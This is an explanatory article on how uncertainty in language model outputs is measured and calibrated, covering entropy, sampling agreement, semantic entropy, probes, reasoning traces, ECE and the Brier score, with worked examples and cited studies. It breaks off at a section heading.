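# Sources of uncertainty in language model outputs and their relation to topic

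## What does it mean for a language model to be uncertain?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, predicts how a text will continue. When asked a question, it spreads its probability over different possible answers, and its uncertainty is how widely it does so. If the question is what the capital of France is, nearly all the probability falls on Paris. If the question is how long a tenant has to contest an eviction, the model may divide the probability among several periods. Researchers measure the spread because a wide spread is often a sign that the answer is wrong, and their measurements differ between subjects such as law, biology and mathematics. Explaining these differences is harder than establishing that they exist, and has to start with where the probabilities come from.

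### From scores to answers

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens match a whole word. Words in other languages are split more often. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, for example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. For every token that could come next, the model computes a score, called a logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

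The textbook gives an example using the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The system then has to pick a token. Always picking the most likely one is called greedy decoding, but Jurafsky and Martin describe the resulting text as generic and often repetitive. Most systems therefore sample, which means they draw the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. The chosen token is added to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends. If the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely first token, after which "Darwin" becomes a likely second. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole answer.

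The scores come from training, which has two phases. In pretraining, the model goes through an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In the example above, the penalty is about 0.8 if the text continues with "all" and about 2.5 if it continues with "that". Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to lower the average penalty. This rewards accurate prediction of the text, which matches the truth only to the extent that the text is true. In their survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly describe a model's probabilities as reflecting how plausible an answer is given the training text.

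Post-training is all the training after that first phase. Developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, on pairs of answers that people have ranked, and on tasks such as mathematics problems that a program can grade. All of this shifts the same next-token probabilities, so the probabilities the model uses to answer a user result from both phases.

### Measuring the spread

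Suppose that a model, faced with the question of Australia's capital, puts 0.70 on Canberra, 0.25 on Sydney and 0.05 on Melbourne. The usual measure of spread is entropy. To compute it, one multiplies each probability *p* by its natural logarithm, adds up the products and reverses the sign:

H = −Σ *p* log *p* = 0.250 + 0.347 + 0.150 ≈ 0.75 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when one answer has all the probability. For three answers, its maximum is about 1.10 nats, which occurs when they are equally likely.

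The calculation is over answers, and the same answer can be worded in different ways. Yang and colleagues give the example of "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali". A model that splits its probability evenly between these sentences is uncertain about its first token but certain about the city. Entropy over meanings, which counts the two sentences as one answer, is called semantic entropy. Estimating it takes some work because nobody can list every sentence a model might produce.

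The calculation also assumes one fixed input. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, point out that the choice of words is another source of variation, since a person who wants to know the capital of Scotland might type a full question or just "capital scotland".

Temperature, a number by which the system divides every score before applying softmax, also changes the spread directly. Low temperatures increase the differences between scores, and high ones reduce them. For the four-word example, the probabilities and their entropies are as follows.

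| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.38 |

The model has learned the same things in every row. Herbold and Lemmerich even say that choosing a temperature amounts to choosing a different language model. Comparing entropy between two subjects is therefore of little use unless the temperature is the same for both.

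### Spread, confidence, accuracy and difficulty

In everyday speech, "the model is unsure" can refer to any of several quantities that can vary independently. Spread is a property of the whole set of possible answers, whereas confidence is a score from 0 to 1 for a single answer, representing the model's probability that the answer is correct. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, write uncertainty as a function of the question alone and confidence as a function of the question and the answer together. In the Australian example, the entropy is 0.75 nats whatever the model replies. If token probabilities supply the confidence score, it is 0.70 for Canberra and 0.05 for Melbourne. Because it samples its answers, even a model with very little uncertainty will occasionally produce one in which it has low confidence.

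Stated confidence is what the model writes when a user asks how sure it is, such as "90%" or "I think so". The model generates these words token by token like any others, and the "90%" need not match the 0.70. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that such statements partly imitate how people express certainty in the training text.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it depends on facts outside the model. A second model might put 0.97 on Sydney and 0.03 on Canberra. Its entropy would be about 0.13 nats, less than a fifth of the first model's, but its usual answer would be wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give a real example in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, where the image classifier EfficientNet wrongly labels a photograph "stone wall" with 87.63 per cent certainty.

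A model's uncertainty also differs from how difficult people find a question. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce a scathing film review that a trained model switched from classifying as negative to positive when "this sorry movie" was changed to "that sorry movie". No human reader would find the second version harder. Conversely, Beigi, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Rethinking the Uncertainty* that models may confidently answer questions that nobody can answer, such as how many planets there are in the universe.

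### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Statisticians have long distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, and learning more can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself, so further information can't remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land on heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person might give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but only the question about the word can be settled by looking up the answer in a dictionary.

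A standard formula splits the entropy of a prediction into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The aleatoric part is the entropy that would remain, on average, if one knew which model of the world was true, and the epistemic part is the rest. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and a trick coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The best forecast for the first toss of either coin is a one-half chance of heads, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats. This entropy is entirely aleatoric for the fair coin and entirely epistemic for the trick coin, because a single toss of the trick coin would remove it. One therefore cannot tell from the entropy of a prediction alone which kind of uncertainty is present.

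Researchers disagree about how to apply this division, even to the trick coin. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) discuss an equivalent case in *Position*. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the remaining possibilities call it maximal, while those who count the remaining possibilities call it close to minimal, since only two are left. Measurements have not clearly separated the two kinds of uncertainty either. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments on image classifiers in which estimates of the two kinds rose and fell almost in step, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

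Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on what information one can collect. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that a coin toss becomes more predictable to anyone who knows the coin's full physical state. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a sharper result using two regions of input. All the training data come from the first region, where the labels are random coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the label in the second. No amount of data from the first region reduces uncertainty about the second region's label, but one observation from the second region removes it. This uncertainty is wholly epistemic by the formula above, but not epistemic at all by the common definition, under which epistemic uncertainty vanishes with more training data. Similarly, a language model could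 train on any amount of English text without learning what *kichwa* means.

Language adds a further complication because people ask questions that have more than one reading. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that has learned both facts can reasonably divide its probability between them, because no training text contains the user's intention. Liu and colleagues class such uncertainty as aleatoric because even a perfect model could not resolve it. But a chatbot can ask which film the user means, and the reply removes the uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the label depends on whether one considers a fixed moment in the conversation or allows for the next question.

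The second view seems closer to how people use these systems. It also implies that learning more can raise a model's uncertainty, contrary to what the classical picture suggests. A model that has learned only about the 2016 film has only one valid answer available and may put all its probability on Johansson. Teaching it about the 1967 film as well would spread that probability over more answers.

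Herbold and Lemmerich drop the two-way division, calling it unclear in many cases and irrelevant to many applications. For language, asking where the spread comes from is more informative. The model may not have learned the answer, the question may have several readings, or several answers may be correct.

### Topic

The topic of an input is its subject matter, identified either by a label such as "biology" or by an algorithm that groups similar inputs. A domain is a broad group of topics, such as health or law. Many labels come from tests like MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions sorted by school and professional subject. The label can also be part of the input. For example, Jurafsky and Martin print an MMLU prompt whose first line identifies the subject as high school computer science.

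Suppose a model's entropy averages 0.9 nats on a set of law questions and 0.4 on a set of biology questions. The model may have seen less legal text in training, but unfamiliarity does not reliably produce a wide spread of answers. Liu and colleagues observe that models often make overconfident false statements on unfamiliar topics, so the lower figure for biology does not prove that the model has learned more biology. The questions may also differ in ways that have little to do with what the model has learned. For example, a tenant who asks how long they have to contest an eviction has not said which country they are in. Adding the country's name does not change the subject, so if the spread then collapses, the missing name caused it. The subject would matter only because people often leave such details out of legal questions.

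## How can uncertainty about a single answer be estimated?

To report an average uncertainty for a topic, such as 0.9 nats on law questions, a researcher first has to estimate the uncertainty on each question. Because nobody can list every answer the model might write, researchers estimate it from the token probabilities of one answer, from several answers to the same question, from what the model writes about its own confidence, or from the model's internal activations. These methods differ widely in how much computation they need, and some cannot be used on commercial models that reveal only text.

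Comparisons of these methods often use two measures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

### Token probabilities

The cheapest methods reuse probabilities that the model computes anyway while it writes. If an answer has *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the probability of the whole answer is their product:

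sequence probability = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Suppose a model names the author of *The Origin of Species* with "Charles" at 0.80 and "Darwin" at 0.95. The sequence probability is 0.76. A 20-token sentence in which every token has a probability of 0.95 scores only 0.36, although the model was at least as sure at every step. Perplexity removes this penalty on length by averaging the logarithms:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

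Perplexity has a minimum of 1, and lower values mean more certainty. The two-word answer has a perplexity of 1.15 and the sentence has a perplexity of 1.05, so the order is now reversed, with the sentence as the more certain answer.

Both formulas use only the tokens that the model chose. If a chosen token had a probability of 0.4, they give the same result whether the other 0.6 lay on a single rival or on hundreds of unlikely words. Mean token entropy takes the whole distribution into account. With *H*ᵢ as the entropy of the next-token distribution at position *i*, it is:

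mean token entropy = (1/*n*) Σ *H*ᵢ

All three scores need token probabilities but no further text from the model. Their main weakness is that they measure uncertainty about words, including the choice between phrasings of the same fact. Also, most tokens in a sentence carry grammar. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", only the last word answers the question, and averaging dilutes the uncertainty about that word with the uncertainty about the other five. Liu and colleagues describe variants that give more weight to the tokens that matter most for the meaning.

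Long answers cause a further problem for scores that are multiplied across tokens, because the product can shrink to almost zero even when each token scores highly. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested a more refined score, claim-conditioned probability, on scientific questions. At each position, it compares the likely alternatives that agree in meaning with the chosen token and those that contradict it, then multiplies the results across the answer. The product fell to almost zero for right and wrong answers alike. Instruction-tuned models averaged 1,123 tokens per answer on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. If each token scored 0.99, the product would be about one in 80,000.

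### Agreement among samples

One way to estimate uncertainty is to ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on, and measure how often the answers agree. The simplest score is the share of samples that give the most common answer, which researchers call self-consistency. If six of ten samples name Canberra as Australia's capital, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne, the score is 0.6. An alternative is the entropy of the counts, which also reflects how the minority answers are distributed.

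Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, computed this entropy from five samples per question. A small program first extracted the final number or option letter, so that "26" and "26.00" counted as one answer. Five samples allow only seven entropy values, including 0 if all agree, 0.50 nats for a four-to-one split, and 1.61 nats if all five differ. The scale is coarse, but knowing whether all five answers agree already provides much of the information.

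Measuring agreement between sampled answers requires only their text, but the model must generate a complete answer for each sample. The method also cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. For example, the model that assigns a probability of 0.97 to Sydney would usually get a perfect agreement score.

Repeating one prompt also doesn't show how its wording affects the answer. The SPUQ method therefore paraphrases the question and may change the temperature too. It then averages how similar the new answers are to the original one, giving more weight to paraphrases closer to the original question. Other methods compare the reasoning behind the answers, for example by checking how many steps in one answer's reasoning also occur in another's. These methods can distinguish answers that rest on the same argument from answers that agree by accident, but they require many more comparisons.

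### Semantic entropy and graph measures

Answers are easy to count when they are numbers or letters. Free-form answers must first be grouped by meaning, which semantic entropy does in three steps. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes these steps.

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group them by meaning. A separate classifier, called a natural language inference model, judges whether one text entails another. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. "Canberra, which was founded in 1913" entails "Canberra", but the reverse fails, so a strict classifier would keep these two apart.
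3. Compute the share of answers in each group and take the entropy of the shares.

Suppose ten answers about Australia's capital are all worded differently, with six meaning Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. Then:

semantic entropy = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90 nats

If every wording counted as a different answer, each would have a share of one tenth and the entropy would be log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. The difference of 1.40 nats comes from variation in phrasing and doesn't measure uncertainty about which city is the capital.

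The version above needs only text. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes another version that weights the groups by the probabilities of the answers in them, so it also needs token probabilities. In both versions, the classifier requires computation beyond that used for sampling. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so checking every pair in both directions takes 90 judgements.

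Strict grouping is awkward when two answers overlap only in part. Graph measures instead treat the answers as points and use the degree of entailment between each pair, from 0 to 1, as the strength of the link between them. The measure Deg is 1 minus the average link strength, counting each answer's link to itself. In the Australian example, with full links inside the groups and none between them, 36 + 9 + 1 = 46 of the 100 ordered pairs match, so Deg is 0.54. EigV uses the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the links. It equals the number of groups when they are perfectly separate, here 3, and can fall between whole numbers when they overlap. A third measure, Ecc, uses the same matrix to assign each answer a position and averages the distances from the centre.

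A single score for a longer text may not show that one sentence is wrong. SelfCheckGPT therefore scores each sentence separately by averaging the probabilities that other sampled answers to the same prompt contradict it.

These methods also miss repeated mistakes, and they can sort answers wrongly. They respond to any spread in meaning, including spread caused by an ambiguous question or several correct answers. Long answers remain a problem. Müller and colleagues left semantic entropy out of their benchmark after finding that scientific answers often broke down into tens or hundreds of trivial claims that would each have needed a separate check.

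### Asking the model

Stated confidence is the easiest estimate to obtain, since the user only has to ask the model for a number along with the answer. In a variant called TopK, the model lists several candidate answers with a probability for each, which makes it consider alternatives. Another variant adds "none of the above" and requires the probabilities to sum to 1. If the output expresses doubt only in words, a rule or a second model has to convert the words into a number. For example, "I am not very sure" might become 0.3.

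Asking a model to state its confidence as a number takes only a few extra tokens and works on any model, but the numbers can be uninformative. Müller and colleagues found that models gave only a few different scores, most of them high. For instruction-tuned models, the scores did not correlate with accuracy. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, which write a reasoning trace, did somewhat better on the hardest questions.

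Another approach shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and uses the probability of the "A" token as the confidence score, called P(True). This requires access to token probabilities and one short extra pass. P(True) can take any value between 0 and 1, so it should be finer than a number the model writes out, but many models in the Müller benchmark gave nearly every answer a score close to 1. The benchmark paper attributes this to instruction tuning, which concentrates the probability on one label in most of the model families examined.

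The phrasing of the request also matters. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared six ways of obtaining an uncertainty estimate from three open reasoning models. In three of them, a second pass read the finished reasoning trace and rated it. These three used identical traces and answers and differed only in the instruction. On mathematics, AUROC was 0.74 with an instruction to verify the steps, 0.70 with a plain request, and 0.68 with an instruction to look for hedging language. The hedging instruction gave the worst result of the six in science and the humanities too.

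The same written confidence statement can yield more than one confidence score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a score based on the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow "0." in the statement. If a model writes "0.9" after putting 0.6 on the digit 9 and 0.4 on the digit 5, its written confidence is 0.9, but the probability-weighted average is 0.74. The paper also reports that training aimed at stated confidence raised the AUROC of the digit-based score from 0.84 to 0.88 on questions like those in the training set, so stated confidence and the digit-based score evidently draw on some of the same information. Still, a difference in confidence between two subjects means little unless the researchers used the same elicitation protocol for both.

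### Hybrid scores

Agreement and stated confidence fail in different ways, which is a reason to combine them. Del and colleagues average the two. If 60 per cent of the sampled answers are Canberra, and their average stated confidence is 0.9, the hybrid score is 0.75.

They tested the scores on 17 tasks in mathematics, science and the humanities. The AUROC values below are averages over the three subject groups.

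| Score | 1 sample | 2 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Agreement | – | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Average of both | – | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Agreement has no entry for one sample because a single answer always agrees with itself. The hybrid with two samples performs better than either score alone with eight samples, and the exact weights hardly matter as long as both scores contribute. With few samples, the two scores rank the questions quite differently, so each adds information the other lacks. As the number of samples grows, the scores become more alike and combining them helps less.

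Reasoning itself may help explain why agreement between samples performed poorly. Del and colleagues found that, at equal token budgets, agreement was markedly less informative when gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly. In a long trace, the model can try several solutions and discard most of them, so disagreement that would otherwise appear between samples may be resolved within each one.

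### Probes on hidden states

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it updates layer by layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts whether the answer will be right. To train a probe, researchers collect the model's answers to many questions, label them right or wrong, and record the hidden states. After training, each prediction takes very little computation and only one pass through the model.

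A probe can in principle catch errors that agreement among sampled answers misses. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a mathematics question put to a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The sampled answers agree on a wrong result, so their semantic entropy is low, but the hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty. The paper also gives the opposite case, an opinion question where the token probabilities are spread over many phrasings but all the answers take the same stance.

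Probes require access to the model's internals and a set of labelled answers. A probe also learns whatever separates right from wrong answers in its training questions, which may be peculiar to those questions. If a probe is trained mostly on biology, its scores on law questions need to be tested separately.

### After the model has reasoned aloud

Reasoning models write a trace before they answer, and this changes what the final token probability means. Suppose the trace ends with "so the capital must be Canberra". The answer is then almost certain to be "Canberra", because the trace has already named it. A probability of 0.99 at this point mainly shows that the model will repeat its conclusion.

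What a user wants to know is how likely the answer is given the question alone. That requires a sum over all the traces the model might have written:

*p*(answer | question) = Σ *p*(trace | question) × *p*(answer | question, trace)

If 60 per cent of the possible traces conclude that the capital is Canberra, 30 per cent Sydney and 10 per cent Melbourne, the final token may have a probability of 0.99 in every trace, even though the probability of Canberra summed over all traces is about 0.6. Sampling complete traces and counting their final answers estimates this sum, so agreement between samples still indicates uncertainty when the final token's probability no longer does.

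Measurements along the trace fit this account. *TERMINATOR* (2026) uses a score called token confidence, the average of −log *p* over the 20 most likely next tokens. The score is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because −log *p* is then large for the other 19. *TERMINATOR* aligned many traces at the point where the final answer first appears and found a consistent spike in token confidence there, with no consistent pattern elsewhere.

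The effect does not occur in every model. Müller and colleagues measured the probability of each answer letter after models had reasoned through multiple-choice questions. For gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, nearly all the probability fell on one letter. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, it remained spread out, and calibration was about as good as in the corresponding base models or better. The reasoning traces of these two models compare several options and include expressions of doubt, which apparently leaves the final choice more open. The researchers suspect that differences in training are responsible, but they could not test this because they had no access to the training data or methods.

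*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes one way to approximate the sum without sampling dozens of traces. The method selects at most ten reasoning tokens on which the answer depends most, then changes them one at a time, considering only alternatives with a probability above 0.01. This keeps the computation small, but it explores only traces that differ from the original by a single token.

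Another option is to score the whole trace. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) reports that standard methods that use the full sequence are poorly calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) between 32.7 and 42.4 per cent. It proposes running a second model over the same text and counting the tokens at which the two models' next-token distributions differ strongly. Confidence based on this count alone had an ECE of 13.0 per cent in a test with access to the models' internals.

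The length of the reasoning trace could serve as an uncertainty score, since models tend to write more when a question is hard. In the Müller benchmark, a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 313 tokens on simple arithmetic word problems and 5,251 on GPQA. Length is easy to measure if the provider shows the trace or reports its size. But some questions take many easy steps, so comparing lengths across subjects could make the model seem uncertain about questions that are only long to work through.

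Length can also affect a confidence score unnoticed. The DeepConf method averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and uses the lowest average in the trace as the score. As a trace gets longer, this minimum can only stay the same or fall. In 8,000 traces from a small open model on two mathematics tests, *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that the score kept falling as traces grew, even within a single trace. A low score may therefore be partly due to the trace's length.

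A similar problem arises for agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) followed four models over up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Researchers should therefore compare any score for long outputs with a simple count before concluding that it detects doubt.

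### How the methods compare

On short factual answers, many of the methods perform about equally well. Ou and colleagues tested 16 of them on models that answered without reasoning first. The table gives AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on trivia questions from TriviaQA.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Token probabilities | None | 0.68 |
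| Mean token entropy | Token probabilities | None | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | None | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities, or text if groups are counted | Several answers and a classifier | 0.70 |
| Deg | Text | Several answers and a classifier | 0.70 |
| EigV | Text | Several answers and a classifier | 0.70 |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short pass | 0.65 |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens | 0.58 |
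| BSDetector, a hybrid of agreement and self-assessment | Text | Several answers and self-assessment | 0.72 |

In this comparison, perplexity does as well as methods that need several answers and a classifier. Averaged over seven measures, three datasets and four small models, Deg and EigV ranked first, followed by sequence probability. The margins are small enough that it could be reasonable to choose a method based on the compute and access it requires.

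The ranking does not hold on other tasks. When the same model had to answer the school mathematics problems of GSM8K without working them out, perplexity scored 0.39, semantic entropy 0.46 and stated confidence 0.55. A value below 0.5 means that right answers tended to look more uncertain than wrong ones. These figures are imprecise because the model got almost everything wrong, but they still show that a method's score on trivia questions is little guarantee of its score on other tasks. Wang and Zhang likewise found that no method was best overall when they compared 24 text-only methods on four models and four dataset settings. Methods that compare candidate answers generally did well, and hybrids did well under most conditions.

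The methods differ more on long scientific answers. Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 responses from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models, with ten samples per prompt, and applied four methods to the same responses. For the multiple-choice questions, the models reasoned about each option separately and judged it correct or incorrect. Stated confidence, P(True) and claim-conditioned probability were poorly calibrated. Only agreement, the share of the other nine samples that reached the same conclusion, matched accuracy well across models and datasets.

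Stated confidence beat agreement in tests by Del and colleagues, which seems to contradict this result, but the two groups measured different things. Müller and colleagues tested whether answers given a confidence of 0.8 are right 80 per cent of the time, whereas Del and colleagues tested only whether right answers score higher than wrong ones. A model that states 0.95 for every right answer and 0.90 for every wrong one would do perfectly on the second test but could do badly on the first. Agreement also works better with more samples, and Müller and colleagues used ten, while Del and colleagues used two to eight.

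Agreement worked on long answers, but all the questions had a final number or a yes-or-no judgement that a program or a second model could extract and compare. An essay on contract law has neither, so it is much harder to decide whether two essays agree.

### Closed models that reveal no probabilities

Many commercial models are available only through interfaces that hide token probabilities and hidden states, which rules out perplexity, token entropy and probes. P(True) is also unavailable in its original form, though one could ask the true-or-false question many times and count the replies. Agreement, semantic entropy computed from counts, graph measures, paraphrasing, stated confidence and their hybrids remain usable because they need only the text of the answers. *Probability is Not Enough* reports that, in black-box settings, counting the tokens at which two models disagree gave better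 calibration than the original stated confidence.

Arana and colleagues tested the entropy of five answers on four closed models from 2024 and 2025, using 130 prompts. AUROC was 0.64 for GPT-4o, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o made so few mistakes that its true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.51 to 0.77. AUROC also varied by task. It was 0.96 for detecting failures to follow formatting instructions, but only 0.68 on mathematics and 0.66 on multiple-choice questions. Semantic entropy did about equally well because the researchers grouped answers by exact match after cleaning up the format, which makes the two scores nearly identical.

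GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so the closest evidence for the closed reasoning models of 2026 comes from open ones that researchers studied using only their text. On that evidence, the most efficient method is to request two complete answers, each with a stated confidence, and average the level of agreement between the answers with their stated confidence. Further samples help less, and each requires another full reasoning trace. If the provider hides the trace, methods that rate or compare reasoning steps can't be used, but this method still works because it needs only the final answers and their stated confidence.

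## How is a confidence score checked against the truth?

Checking a confidence score of 0.8 takes many answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. Researchers ask the model questions with known answers, record a confidence score for each reply, and mark each reply right or wrong. About 80 per cent of the replies with a confidence of about 0.8 should be right. The marking must also be accurate. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, had to drop a finding about four models after discovering that the automatic marker marked right answers wrong when they appeared inside longer sentences.

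### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram groups answers into bins by confidence and shows each bin as a point, with its mean confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. If a model is perfectly calibrated, all its points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, drew these diagrams for 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' average stated confidence was 88 per cent, but only 79 per cent of their answers were right.

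Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions as follows.

| Mean confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
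|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 41 | 0.82 | +0.08 |

ECE = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.08

The model's confidence is off by 8 percentage points on average. Some papers square the gaps before averaging and then take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. The result for this table is almost the same, 0.082.

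### Bins, sample size and direction

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Merging the first two rows of the table gives 50 answers with a mean confidence of 0.62 and an accuracy of 0.58. The ECE then falls to 0.06, although the answers are the same, because the underconfidence in the first row cancels part of the overconfidence in the second. The treatment of bin edges can also matter, since models tend to give round numbers. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which tested models on examination questions and case descriptions, reports that several of them, including GPT-6 Sol, often gave probabilities exactly on the edge of a bin.

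A more serious problem is that small samples tend to inflate the ECE. The formula uses the absolute value of each gap, so random errors in different bins can't cancel out. If a perfectly calibrated model gave the same confidence scores as in the table, chance alone would produce an average ECE of about 0.05. With 10,000 answers in the same proportions, the average would be about 0.005. The 0.08 in the table is therefore only weak evidence of miscalibration.

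Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this bias in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating classifiers whose true calibration error they knew. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Adding bins did not always help, because each bin then held fewer answers. The best number of bins grew with the sample size. Because of this bias, a topic with 100 questions will tend to look worse calibrated than one with 1,000, even if the model is equally well calibrated on both. In MMLU, many subjects have about 100 test questions, while professional law has more than 1,500.

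Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of answers instead of equal widths, and an estimator that subtracts the expected bias. A newer alternative, *V-ECE* (2026), uses no bins. It fits a function that corrects the model's confidence, then uses separate data to estimate how large the corrections need to be. For the absolute-value version of the error, the estimate is unbiased as long as the function always corrects in the right direction.

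ECE also hides whether a model is too confident or not confident enough. The simplest remedy is to report signed overconfidence as well:

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

For the table, signed overconfidence is 0.76 − 0.70 = +0.06. Calculating it requires no bins, and a negative value means underconfidence. In the rheumatology paper, a model called Laya had an average confidence of 0.716 but an accuracy of only 9.6 per cent. Its overconfidence was +0.62, close to its ECE of 0.646, so nearly all of its calibration error was in one direction. Signed overconfidence can't replace ECE because a model that is overconfident on half its answers and equally underconfident on the rest scores zero.

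### The Brier score

The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. The expected score is lowest when the stated confidence equals the actual chance of being right, a property that makes it what statisticians call a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right, a confidence of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while a confidence of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.25. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score for this reason to compare the stated confidence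 of 15 models on 200 questions, and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

If all the answers in a row of the table have exactly the confidence shown, their Brier score is 0.202. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + outcome variance

- Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so despite its name, lower is better. Here it is 0.2 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.10² + 0.5 × 0.08² = 0.0067.
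- Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level departs from the overall accuracy of 0.70. Here it is 0.2 × 0.15² + 0.3 × 0.10² + 0.5 × 0.12² = 0.0147.
- Outcome variance depends only on overall accuracy. Here it is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21.

The sum is 0.0067 − 0.0147 + 0.21 = 0.202. Outcome variance is by far the largest part, as it often is, so a difference in Brier score between two subjects may mostly reflect a difference in accuracy. Reporting the three parts separately shows whether it does.

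### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

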